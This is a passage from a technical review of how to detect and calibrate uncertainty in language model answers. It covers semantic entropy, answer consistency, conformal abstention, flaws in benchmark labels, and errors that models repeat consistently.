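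The study cannot establish why instruction tuning does this, but the training objectives suggest a reason. Suppose, on questions of a certain kind, C is right two-thirds of the time and D one-third. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed, and it is lowest on average when the model gives C a probability of two-thirds. Now suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers C with probability q and D otherwise gets an average reward of (2/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q) = 1/3 + q/3. This is highest at q = 1, so the reward pushes the model towards certainty even where certainty is unjustified.

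Expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, can be low even when a model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. A model that reports 95% confidence for every answer has an expected calibration error of zero if it is right 95% of the time. On a harder set of questions, the same model would look badly calibrated only because its accuracy had dropped.

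Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities collapsed as in instruction-tuned models. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models compared several options, and their calibration was close to that of base models or better, but their reasoning was much longer. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this split, because it follows the provider more closely than model size or architecture. One of the DeepSeek models is a retrained version of Meta's Llama, which fits that explanation.

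The evidence for a provider effect is still weak. Each provider contributed only one or two reasoning models, and Mistral's own models differed, since its instruction-tuned models kept a spread of probabilities and its reasoning model, Magistral, did not. Magistral also rarely finished reasoning within the 4,096-token limit, so the researchers cut it off and added a sentence instructing it to choose a letter, which may have affected the measured probabilities.

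### Why three of the four measures failed on long answers

When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the models mostly gave one of a few high values. Müller and colleagues found no relation between those values and accuracy in instruction-tuned models. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on GPQA and SciBench.

P(True) depends on the probability of a single label, so it is subject to the collapse described above. Many models gave values close to 1 for both right and wrong answers. Müller and colleagues showed the model only its own answer. Farquhar and colleagues' version, which did better, also included other samples and worked examples.

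Claim-conditioned probability failed because token confidences were multiplied over whole responses. If each token has a confidence of 0.99, a 500-token response scores 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. At 2,403 tokens, the average length on GPQA, the score is about 3 in 100 billion, so right and wrong answers both end up near zero. A single mistaken entailment judgement also affects the whole score, and grammatical words contribute factors unrelated to the facts. The method was designed for individual claims, so this result is evidence against multiplying over whole responses but is little evidence about the method's original use.

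Of the four measures, only answer consistency tracked accuracy, across model families and for both multiple-choice and numerical questions. Müller and colleagues suggest this is because it compares independent attempts, while the other three measures use only one. A model can show high confidence at every step of a derivation and still reach a different number on the next attempt.

Sampling takes a lot of compute for models that reason at length. Qwen3's reasoning model averaged 6,827 tokens per response on GPQA, so ten responses to one prompt take about 68,000 tokens. Judging a question's four options separately, with ten responses for each, takes about 273,000.

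### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when agreement between a model's answers should match accuracy. The paper defines semantic confidence as the share of a model's answers that have the most common meaning, and calls a model semantically calibrated if this share matches how often the most common answer is right. It is surprising that models are ever semantically calibrated, because pretraining rewards only the prediction of tokens.

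The argument starts from a model that fails the test. Suppose that its semantic confidence is 70% on some questions but the leading answer is right only 60% of the time. One adjustment would correct this. Multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by a factor e^τ, leave the other answers alone, and rescale:

P′(s | x) ∝ P(s | x) × e^τ if s has the leading meaning, and P(s | x) otherwise

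A factor of 0.64 lowers the confidence from 70% to 60%. The average pretraining loss then falls by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.02 nats per question

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, with τ depending only on the confidence, can lower its loss. If pretraining makes every easy improvement, the model should end up calibrated.

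The adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate how likely it is to end up giving its leading answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so it must start shifting probability away from that answer at the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if such estimates were available throughout the answer. The claim that training finds these improvements is still an assumption, with partial theoretical support.

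The theory predicts calibration in base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences, which uses a different loss. The prediction also doesn't extend to models that write out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought), because a model cannot predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from two mathematics sets (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models were typically overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version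 fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

With chain-of-thought, base models became underconfident on mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. The researchers also trained small add-ons on GSM8K to predict each base model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated.

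Neither the theory nor the tests cover the natural sciences directly. The theory applies to questions that resemble the training data, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a question set built around popular misconceptions. The theory may also fail on questions at the edge of a research field.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Müller and colleagues present their result as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' finding to harder reasoning, but that finding was about base models answering directly. Müller and colleagues tested instruction-tuned and reasoning models that worked through each problem, and Nakkiran and colleagues had found that calibration breaks down under those conditions.

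| | Müller and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | instruction-tuned and reasoning | base and instruction-tuned |
| Questions | multiple choice and numerical, mostly science | open-ended mathematics and trivia |
| Answers per prompt | 10 | 50 |
| Answers scored | every sampled answer | the most common answer |
| Main summary | correlation of confidence with accuracy | calibration error |
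| Result for instruction-tuned models | well calibrated | often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |

Much of the disagreement may come from how the two studies summarise calibration. Müller and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and calculated the correlation between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose answers with 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% agreement are right 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the confidence is always 20 points too high, which a measure of calibration error would show.

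The multiple-choice design raises the correlation further. Each response accepts or rejects one option, and the correlation includes every verdict, even those in the minority. If seven responses accept an option and three reject it, seven verdicts have a confidence of 0.7 and three have a confidence of 0.3, and either the seven or the three are correct. Accuracy at 0.3 must therefore equal one minus accuracy at 0.7, and accuracy at 0.5 must be one half. Confidence and accuracy will rise together whenever majorities are right more than half the time.

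This effect can be large. If majorities of every size, from six to ten out of ten, were right 60% of the time, the size of a majority would give no information about whether to trust it, but the correlation would still be 0.90. Each confidence level also counts equally, however few answers it contains. The numerical questions do not have this exact symmetry.

Müller and colleagues also plotted accuracy against confidence for each model and dataset, and described the curves for answer consistency as well aligned. Their evidence that agreement between answers predicts correctness is strong, and Nakkiran and colleagues' results don't contradict it. The evidence that the share of matching answers can be read as a probability of being correct is much weaker. On GSM8K, which both studies used, Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were underconfident when they reasoned first,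 but on harder mathematics the models were overconfident. If nine out of ten answers match, the chance that they are right may therefore be above or below 90%, depending on the model and the questions.

### Where semantic entropy now stands

Other comparisons use AUROC, which measures ranking but not calibration. *OpenHalDet* reports scores for 16 detectors on four Llama and Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The figures below are averages over the four models, calculated from the published scores. The general column covers eight question-answering sets. TheoremQA contains problems that require scientific and mathematical theorems.

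| Measure | General questions | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| SAPLMA (internal-state classifier) | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| MIND (internal-state classifier) | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Semantic entropy has the lowest score in the table on general questions, and on TheoremQA it scores well below entropy over wordings. This reverses the original result, probably in part because TheoremQA answers contain whole chains of reasoning. Two derivations of the same number rarely entail each other, so each may form its own cluster and give nearly every question the maximum entropy. Müller and colleagues avoided this by extracting the final answer before comparing responses. The benchmark also drew only five samples per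 question, half as many as the original test.

P(True) does better here than Müller and colleagues' results would suggest. Scores of 0.999 and 0.99 can still separate right answers from wrong ones, even if both are useless as probabilities. These figures suggest that Müller and colleagues go too far in saying that a collapsed distribution has lost any discriminative signal. However, scores this close together do make it hard to set a stable cut-off.

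The classifiers that use internal states have the highest scores, but they had the advantage of test questions much like the ones they had learned from, because *OpenHalDet* gives trainable detectors 60% of each dataset. Farquhar and colleagues' supervised classifier lost accuracy when the topic changed. The semantic entropy probe was also inconsistent, with an AUROC on general questions of 0.81 for one Llama model and 0.66 for a smaller one. On average it scored higher than the semantic entropy it was trained to predict, perhaps because a score based on five answers is noisy and training on many questions smooths out some of the noise.

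Semantic entropy can also miss errors when newer commercial models give the same wrong answer each time they are sampled. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 on seven question sets, which focused on finance and included none from the natural sciences. Depending on the set, all the samples fell into one cluster for 39% to 99% of the questions the model got wrong, which makes semantic entropy zero. On GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62.

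Some of those single clusters may have formed because the researchers grouped answers by embedding similarity instead of entailment. Embedding similarity can merge answers that differ only in a name or a digit. On a set of financial summaries, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49 with GPT-5.4, while a graded measure computed from the same embeddings scored 0.75. The clusters had discarded small but informative differences between answers. The same risk exists in science, where answers may differ only in a gene name, mutation or dose.

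Token probabilities can help detect errors when the answers agree. Pawar and colleagues' TopK score, computed from the same ten answers, adds the average entropy over the most likely candidates for each token to the variance in mean log-probability between answers. Among questions whose answers formed a single cluster, the median score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven sets. The score still missed many errors, since between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers, depending on the set, scored below the median for right answers.

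A second combination, CoCoA, multiplies the improbability of the answer shown to the user by its average dissimilarity to the samples:

CoCoA = −ln P(s | x) × mean of [1 − similarity(s, sᵢ)]

Here s is the answer shown and the sᵢ are the sampled answers. The score is high only if the answer is both improbable and unlike the others. A third method, Stacked, trains a classifier on the token and semantic signals together, using at most 200 labelled questions per set. Stacked had the best AUROC, alone or tied, in 11 of 26 pairings of model and dataset, CoCoA in seven and TopK in five. Measures based on meaning alone were best in one. On every dataset, the best method's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one other method, so the ranking among the combined methods is unsettled.

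Graded measures have done better elsewhere. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 measures on trivia, elementary mathematics and programming, and found Deg and EigV the best overall. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reports that its own graded measure ranked first or second in most pairings of model and dataset, against competitors that included semantic entropy, Deg and EigV.

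In very small models, semantic entropy can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found a slight difference in this direction in a test of four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the AUROC reached 0.53 only after Cherif flipped the score. The models' wrong answers tended to repeat a popular misconception, while their right answers varied more. The test is weak evidence about science because it had only 600 responses and its "scientific" questions came from TruthfulQA, where 93% of the answers were wrong.

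Semantic entropy is best treated as a baseline. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals, but several measures that use the same samples now rank answers better. Most of the tests showing this used models weaker than the current frontier, and few used open-ended scientific questions, so comparing the measures on one's own model and questions is more informative than any published ranking.

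### Which measure to use

Answer consistency is the best starting point for questions with a short final answer, such as a number, a gene or one of several options. It works with any model that returns text and has the strongest evidence on scientific questions. The program should extract the final answer from each response before comparing them, and compare units, mutations and near-identical names strictly. The ten samples can also improve the answer, since the most common answer is often right even without a large majority.

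If the service also provides token probabilities, CoCoA and TopK can use them with little extra computation, and may flag a wrong answer even when all the samples agree on it. The developer should check what the service returns, because GPT-5.4 gave only one candidate per token, which set the entropy part of TopK to zero. If the developer has a few hundred labelled questions from the same field, a trained combination such as Stacked is worth testing.

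Graded measures suit short free-form answers that can partly overlap, such as lists of symptoms or descriptions of a mechanism. Their similarity scores should use entailment as well as embeddings, and developers should test them on pairs of answers that look alike but conflict.

When generating ten answers per question takes too much computation, the choice depends on how much access the developer has to the model. For an open model that regularly receives similar questions, an internal-state classifier ranks answers best and adds almost no computation per question, but the developer must retest it when the subject changes. Without access to the internal state, perplexity and P(True) can help decide which answers a person should see first. Stated confidence needs the least access, but it is too unreliable to use alone.

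Developers should not show users any of these scores as probabilities without adjustment. They can instead measure how often answers at each level of agreement are correct on local questions, and report that figure. This works even if the scores are too high or too low, as long as they still rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. It does not help when right and wrong answers get the same score.

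## Testing a detector and setting the threshold for answering

The developer sets a threshold for the uncertainty score, and the system answers if the score falls below it and abstains otherwise. A lower threshold lets fewer errors through but leaves more questions unanswered. AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so it does not show this trade-off at the single threshold a working system uses.

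### Accuracy among the answers given

Farquhar and colleagues measure the trade-off with rejection accuracy. Rejection accuracy at 80% is the model's accuracy on the questions that remain after the system withholds the most uncertain fifth of its answers. The 80% is the coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 12 of its 20 errors are among its 20 most uncertain answers. If the system withholds those 20 answers, 72 of the remaining 80 are right, so its rejection accuracy at 80% is 90%.

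AURAC, the area under the rejection accuracy curve, averages this accuracy over all levels of coverage. It depends on the model's accuracy as well as the detector's quality. If the model is right a share *a* of the time, a useless detector has an AURAC of about *a* and a perfect one has a(1 − ln a). The range is 0.80 to 0.98 for a model with 80% accuracy, and 0.40 to 0.77 for one with 40%. A useless detector on the first model therefore has a higher AURAC than a perfect detector on the second, so detectors can be compared by AURAC only on the same set of answers.

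The average can also hide that different detectors do best at different levels of coverage, the share of claims the system keeps. On factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4, semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy when the system kept more than 80% of the claims. Below that, P(True) did slightly better. A developer who knows what coverage the system needs should compare detectors at that coverage.

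### How a better model changes the value of a flag

Take a detector that flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and give it 1,000 questions.

| | 20% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 140 of 200 | 14 of 20 |
| Right answers flagged | 160 of 800 | 196 of 980 |
| Answers given | 700 | 790 |
| Error rate among answers given | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 7% |

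The detector separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both columns, but the better model's flagged answers are much less likely to be wrong. An expert who reviews the weaker model's flagged answers finds errors in almost half of them. With the better model, the expert finds only one error per 15 flagged answers, and may stop reading them carefully.

A detector's usefulness therefore changes as models improve, even if it still catches 70% of errors. It may also catch a smaller share, because the easiest errors to detect can be the first to disappear. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on two open models. The detectors missed 34% of the errors on questions that a model got wrong under every rephrasing tried. Once the researchers excluded questions on which the model admitted uncertainty when invited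 to, the detectors missed 50% of the remaining errors.

### What an error costs

The system should answer only if the probability of error times the cost of an error is less than the cost of abstaining:

P(error) < cost of abstaining / cost of an error

If an error is 20 times as bad as an abstention, the highest acceptable probability of error for an answer is 5%. The test-scoring rule described earlier sets the same limit when the required confidence is 95%.

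Applied to the 1,000 questions, with the cost of one abstention as the unit, the rule gives these totals:

| Policy | 20% of answers wrong | 2% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 4,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Withhold flagged answers | 1,500 | 330 | 265 |
| Answer nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The error rate among the weakest model's unflagged answers is above the 5% limit, so answering nothing gives a lower total penalty. If 2% of a model's answers are wrong, the detector is worth using, although 93% of the answers it flags are correct. If 1% are wrong, only 3.4% of the flagged answers are wrong, so the system should give them too. For this penalty ratio and threshold, the detector reduces the total penalty only if between about 1.5% and 12.3% of the model's answers are wrong.

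The rule requires a probability of error, which a good ranking does not provide. An answer ranked as more doubtful than 80% of the others could have a 4% or a 40% chance of being wrong. The survey by Ou and colleagues lists only ranking evaluations for most methods that compare sampled answers, including semantic entropy.

Another approach sets the threshold by the share of right answers it flags. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, treat detection as a hypothesis test. They take answers labelled correct and record the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at every token. This gives a reference distribution F, where F(h) is the share of those entropies at or below h. The score of a new answer combines its mean and maximum entropy:

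score = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

Across ten models and eight question sets, including BioASQ, this score, which needs only one sample, did about as well as methods that need several. The theoretical guarantees assume that the entropies within an answer are independent, which Villani and colleagues concede is not strictly true. Limiting false alarms also does not determine the error rate among the answers given. In the first example, the detector flags 20% of correct answers in both columns, but the error rate is 8.6% in one and 0.8% in the other.

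### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled questions to choose a threshold with a guarantee, and it assumes nothing about how good the model is. In its basic form it returns a set of answers instead of one. For multiple-choice questions, the steps are:

1. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, say 10%, and collect n labelled questions, say 99.
2. For each question, score how poorly the right option fits the model's output. One such score is 1 minus the share of sampled answers that chose the right option.
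3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here that is the 90th smallest of the 99.
4. For a new question, score every option in the same way and return all those at or below the threshold.

The returned set contains the right option at least 90% of the time. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The same guarantee holds for a poor model, but its sets are larger and may be too large to help. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this guarantee marginal coverage, where "coverage" means the chance that the set contains the right option, not the share of questions answered.

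Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, adapted the idea to systems that give one free-form answer or abstain. As *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes the rule, the system abstains when its confidence is below a value λ, and the labelled questions determine λ. The developer starts with a λ so strict that the system answers nothing, then lowers it for as long as

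(wrong answers given to the labelled questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next answer being wrong. With 999 labelled questions and α at 5%, the system can give at most 49 wrong answers. In tests on closed-book questions, the method kept the error rate within its bound. It abstained much less often than log-probability baselines on a dataset with long responses, and performed about as well as they did on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

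The bound limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers half the questions and gets 5% of all questions wrong, 10% of its answers are wrong. So a developer who sets α at 5% because an error is 20 times as bad as an abstention will let through more errors than that ratio justifies.

The guarantee is also an average over questions like those used for calibration. Suppose that 90% of the questions concern pharmacology and the system gives wrong answers to 2% of them, while 10% concern toxicology and it gives wrong answers to 32%. The average is exactly 5%, which greatly understates the error rate for toxicology. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) makes the same point about predicting how strongly drug candidates bind to their targets, where a guarantee that holds on average can hide understated uncertainty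 for some candidates.

No method can remove this limit entirely. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees for an individual case are impossible without assumptions about the data. Weaker guarantees are possible, such as one for each of several groups chosen in advance. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers software to measure how far a system falls short of a case-by-case guarantee.

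Even the average guarantee can fail in a new field, because the new questions don't come from the same source as the labelled ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to labelled questions whose embeddings resemble those of the new prompts. On MMLU, this method kept closer to the promised rate than standard conformal prediction did when the calibration and test subjects differed. Reweighting cannot help much if none of the labelled questions resemble the new ones.

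### Labels that mark right answers wrong

Every figure so far depends on knowing which answers are wrong. Many studies have decided this by word overlap with a reference answer, often using ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If the sequence has L words, the score is

2L / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

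Studies typically count an answer as correct if it scores above a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5. If the reference is "KRAS G12C", the 14-word answer "Sotorasib is a drug that binds to and inhibits the mutant protein KRAS G12C" scores 4/16, or 0.25, and the answer "KRAS G12D" scores 2/4, or 0.5. A cut-off of 0.3 therefore marks the first answer wrong and the second correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much this matters by running six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The study labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives the mean AUROC over the three datasets for four of the detectors. EigenScore and eRank both use the model's internal state.

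| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

A detector based on internal states performs best for each model when answers are labeled by word overlap. Semantic entropy performs best for both models with the judge's labels, and its scores change least overall between the two sets of labels. The largest fall was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The paper reports this drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score instead of the original one.

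Three people checked 200 of the Mistral answers. ROUGE-L and the judge each caught 96% of the errors, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these percentages do not apply to the Mistral answers as a whole.

Language models can also be poor judges. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared seven model judges with human labels on 900 answers in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement; two human annotators reached 0.81. Many judges marked answers wrong for adding true details missing from the short reference. When prompted to check whether the reference supported each answer, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the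 147 correct answers from a Mistral model.

Changing the criterion corrected much of this. Under the better prompt, the judge was to mark an answer wrong only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific claim. On answers from a Llama model, GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7's started at 0.71 and rose to 0.76, so a judge's response to a vague instruction does not depend on capability alone. A small judge, Llama 3 8B, often made the opposite error and accepted false answers.

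Valjakka and colleagues classify GPT-4's marking in the original test of semantic entropy as a measure of agreement with the reference answers, not of truth.

How a test scores "I don't know" can also distort its results. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, while *OpenHalDet* excludes them. In tests by Kim and colleagues, uncertainty-based detectors gave an average score of 0.61 to replies that expressed uncertainty and 0.43 to 0.54 to confident errors. Counting the uncertain replies as errors makes a detector look better than it is at finding the confident errors that would mislead a user.

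### The effect of answer length

Long answers get low ROUGE-L scores whether or not they are true. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the cut-off for being labelled correct. Several detectors also rate long answers as more likely to be wrong. The correlation between EigenScore and length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. This inflates a detector's measured performance, because it flags long answers that the labels wrongly mark as errors. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

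Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the problem is general. Labelling errors unrelated to the uncertainty score add noise and may pull AUROC towards 0.5, but they do not favour any detector. If the errors and the score share a cause, such as length, the ranking of detectors is biased, and adding test questions will not correct it.

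The two studies disagree about whether answer length remains useful once the labels are better. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last among their measures when a language model judged the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* describes length as a rival to complex detectors even with such a judge. In its results, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, below semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73. The length of a single answer, the measure Santilli and colleagues used, had the lowest score for Llama but beat perplexity for Mistral, so its usefulness seems to depend on the model.

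Length can be a warning sign, since a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that describe chest X-rays, length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78, but it did not help on narrow questions with short answers. Labels can also be biased in favor of longer responses. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found that longer responses got higher marks, since they had more chances to satisfy the items on a marking scheme.

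*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) groups answers by length and matches right and wrong ones within each group, to separate a detector's contribution from that of length. Length alone had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53 in the matched sets, so a detector that scored well on them must have used something other than length.

### Test questions unlike those in use

Some test sets do not contain a model's own errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six test sets in *PARALLAX* and found that four put a correct answer and a false one in the prompt. A detector can then succeed by recognising how the false answers are worded. A simple comparison of the texts, with no access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular test set, and 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu.

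On the two datasets where models wrote their answers freely, that text comparison and most of the 22 detectors fell to chance. On HaluBench, two classifiers trained on internal states scored about 0.91, while every method that needed no labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, where answers are based on supplied passages, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. A high score on prewritten answers is therefore little evidence that a detector will catch the errors a model makes in use.

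### A test for a new scientific field

A developer can avoid most of these problems with a local test, provided that people who know the field do some of the marking.

1. Collect several hundred questions from the people who will use the system, and record the subfield of each. Keep closely related questions together when dividing them into three parts: one for choosing the detector, one for setting the threshold and one for the final test.
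2. Generate the answers with the same model, prompt, temperature and number of samples that the system will use.
3. Ask two experts to mark the same subset of answers as right, wrong or abstained. True details missing from a reference should not count as errors. A model judge can mark the rest if it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.
4. Compare the detector with answer length and perplexity. If it does no better than length, repeat the comparison on right and wrong answers of similar length.
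5. Estimate the error rate at several levels of the score, then use the cost rule to choose the threshold. Small samples can mislead: it takes 59 answers without a single error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to be as confident that it is below 1%.
6. Run the final test once. Report coverage and the error rate among the answers given, both overall and for each subfield. If a subfield exceeds the limit, lower its uncertainty threshold so that the system abstains more often, or send its questions to a person.
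7. After launch, check a random sample of unflagged answers as well as the flagged ones, since no threshold catches every error. The sample must be large: at the 0.8% error rate in the first example, a check of 100 unflagged answers would find no errors 47% of the time.
8. Repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes.

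## Finding wrong answers that the model repeats consistently

If a model incorrectly names KRAS G12D as the target of sotorasib in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the objection to most uncertainty measures. They argue that these measures are a form of clustering, which shows how closely a model's answers agree but not whether they are correct.

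A high entropy score is more informative than a low one. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves this for questions with one right answer. High entropy means that no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. Low entropy means that one answer has nearly all the probability, but that answer may be wrong.

Only the model's general accuracy limits such confident errors. Suppose half of all questions have an entropy below 0.2 nats, which puts the leading answer's probability at 95% or more. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 5%, and the model's loss on that question (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer) is at least 3 nats. If the average loss over all questions is 0.3 nats, confident errors can make up at most 0.3/(0.5 × 3), or 20%, of the low-entropy questions. If the average loss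 is 1 nat, the limit rises to 67%, so it provides little assurance in a field where the model is weak.

### A ceiling on detection

AUROC is an average over pairs of one wrong and one right answer. If a share s of the errors score just like right answers, every pair containing one of them is a coin toss, so

AUROC = (1 − s) × A + s × 0.5

where A is the AUROC on the other errors. With A = 0.95 and s = 0.4, the result is 0.77. Semantic entropy's average of 0.79 in the 2024 test by Farquhar and colleagues would fit a detector that is excellent at finding confabulations but faces 36% consistent errors. It would equally fit a mediocre detector that faces none.

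The real ceiling can be lower, because a consistent error has a discrete semantic entropy of exactly zero and no right answer can score below it. If 80% of right answers also score zero, they tie with the consistent errors, and the other 20% are wrongly ranked as more uncertain than those errors. The 0.5 in the formula then becomes 0.4, and the overall AUROC falls to 0.73.

Consistent errors also set a minimum error rate for a system that abstains when its samples disagree. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 8 of its 20 errors are consistent. The strictest threshold, short of answering nothing, allows an answer only when all ten samples agree. If all ten agree for 64 of the right answers, the system gives 72 answers, of which 8, or 11%, are wrong.

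If a better model still makes the same 8 consistent errors but only half as many of the others, s (the share of errors that are consistent) rises from 40% to 57%. The AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.69, even though the detector is as good as before at finding the other errors. Developers can estimate s for their own system by measuring the share of wrong answers in a labelled test set for which all the samples agreed.

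### How common consistent errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer on TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5, and called the error consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

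The number of wrong answers that count as consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 80% and the right one 20%, and the choice depends on a single token. At a temperature of 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is about 4%. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 94%, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to about 40%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted might therefore have varied at a higher temperature. Pawar and colleagues found that the share of HotpotQA questions whose samples formed a single cluster fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose.

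Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for high-certainty errors on questions that a model can answer correctly. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly every time when asked plainly. They then put each question in a new context, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

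Instruction tuning increased the models' certainty in their wrong answers. About 20% of a Mistral base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty in errors was about the same for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as for the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly higher. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range.

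| Study | Errors considered | Test of consistency or certainty | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Dai and Li | a LLaMA model's errors on SQuAD | ten identical samples | about 12% |
| *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* | errors on questions the model can answer | certainty above a threshold | 10–40% |
| *HACK* | errors on questions the model can answer | certainty above a threshold | 9–43% |
| Pawar and colleagues | errors on seven sets, mainly finance | all samples in one cluster | 39–99% |

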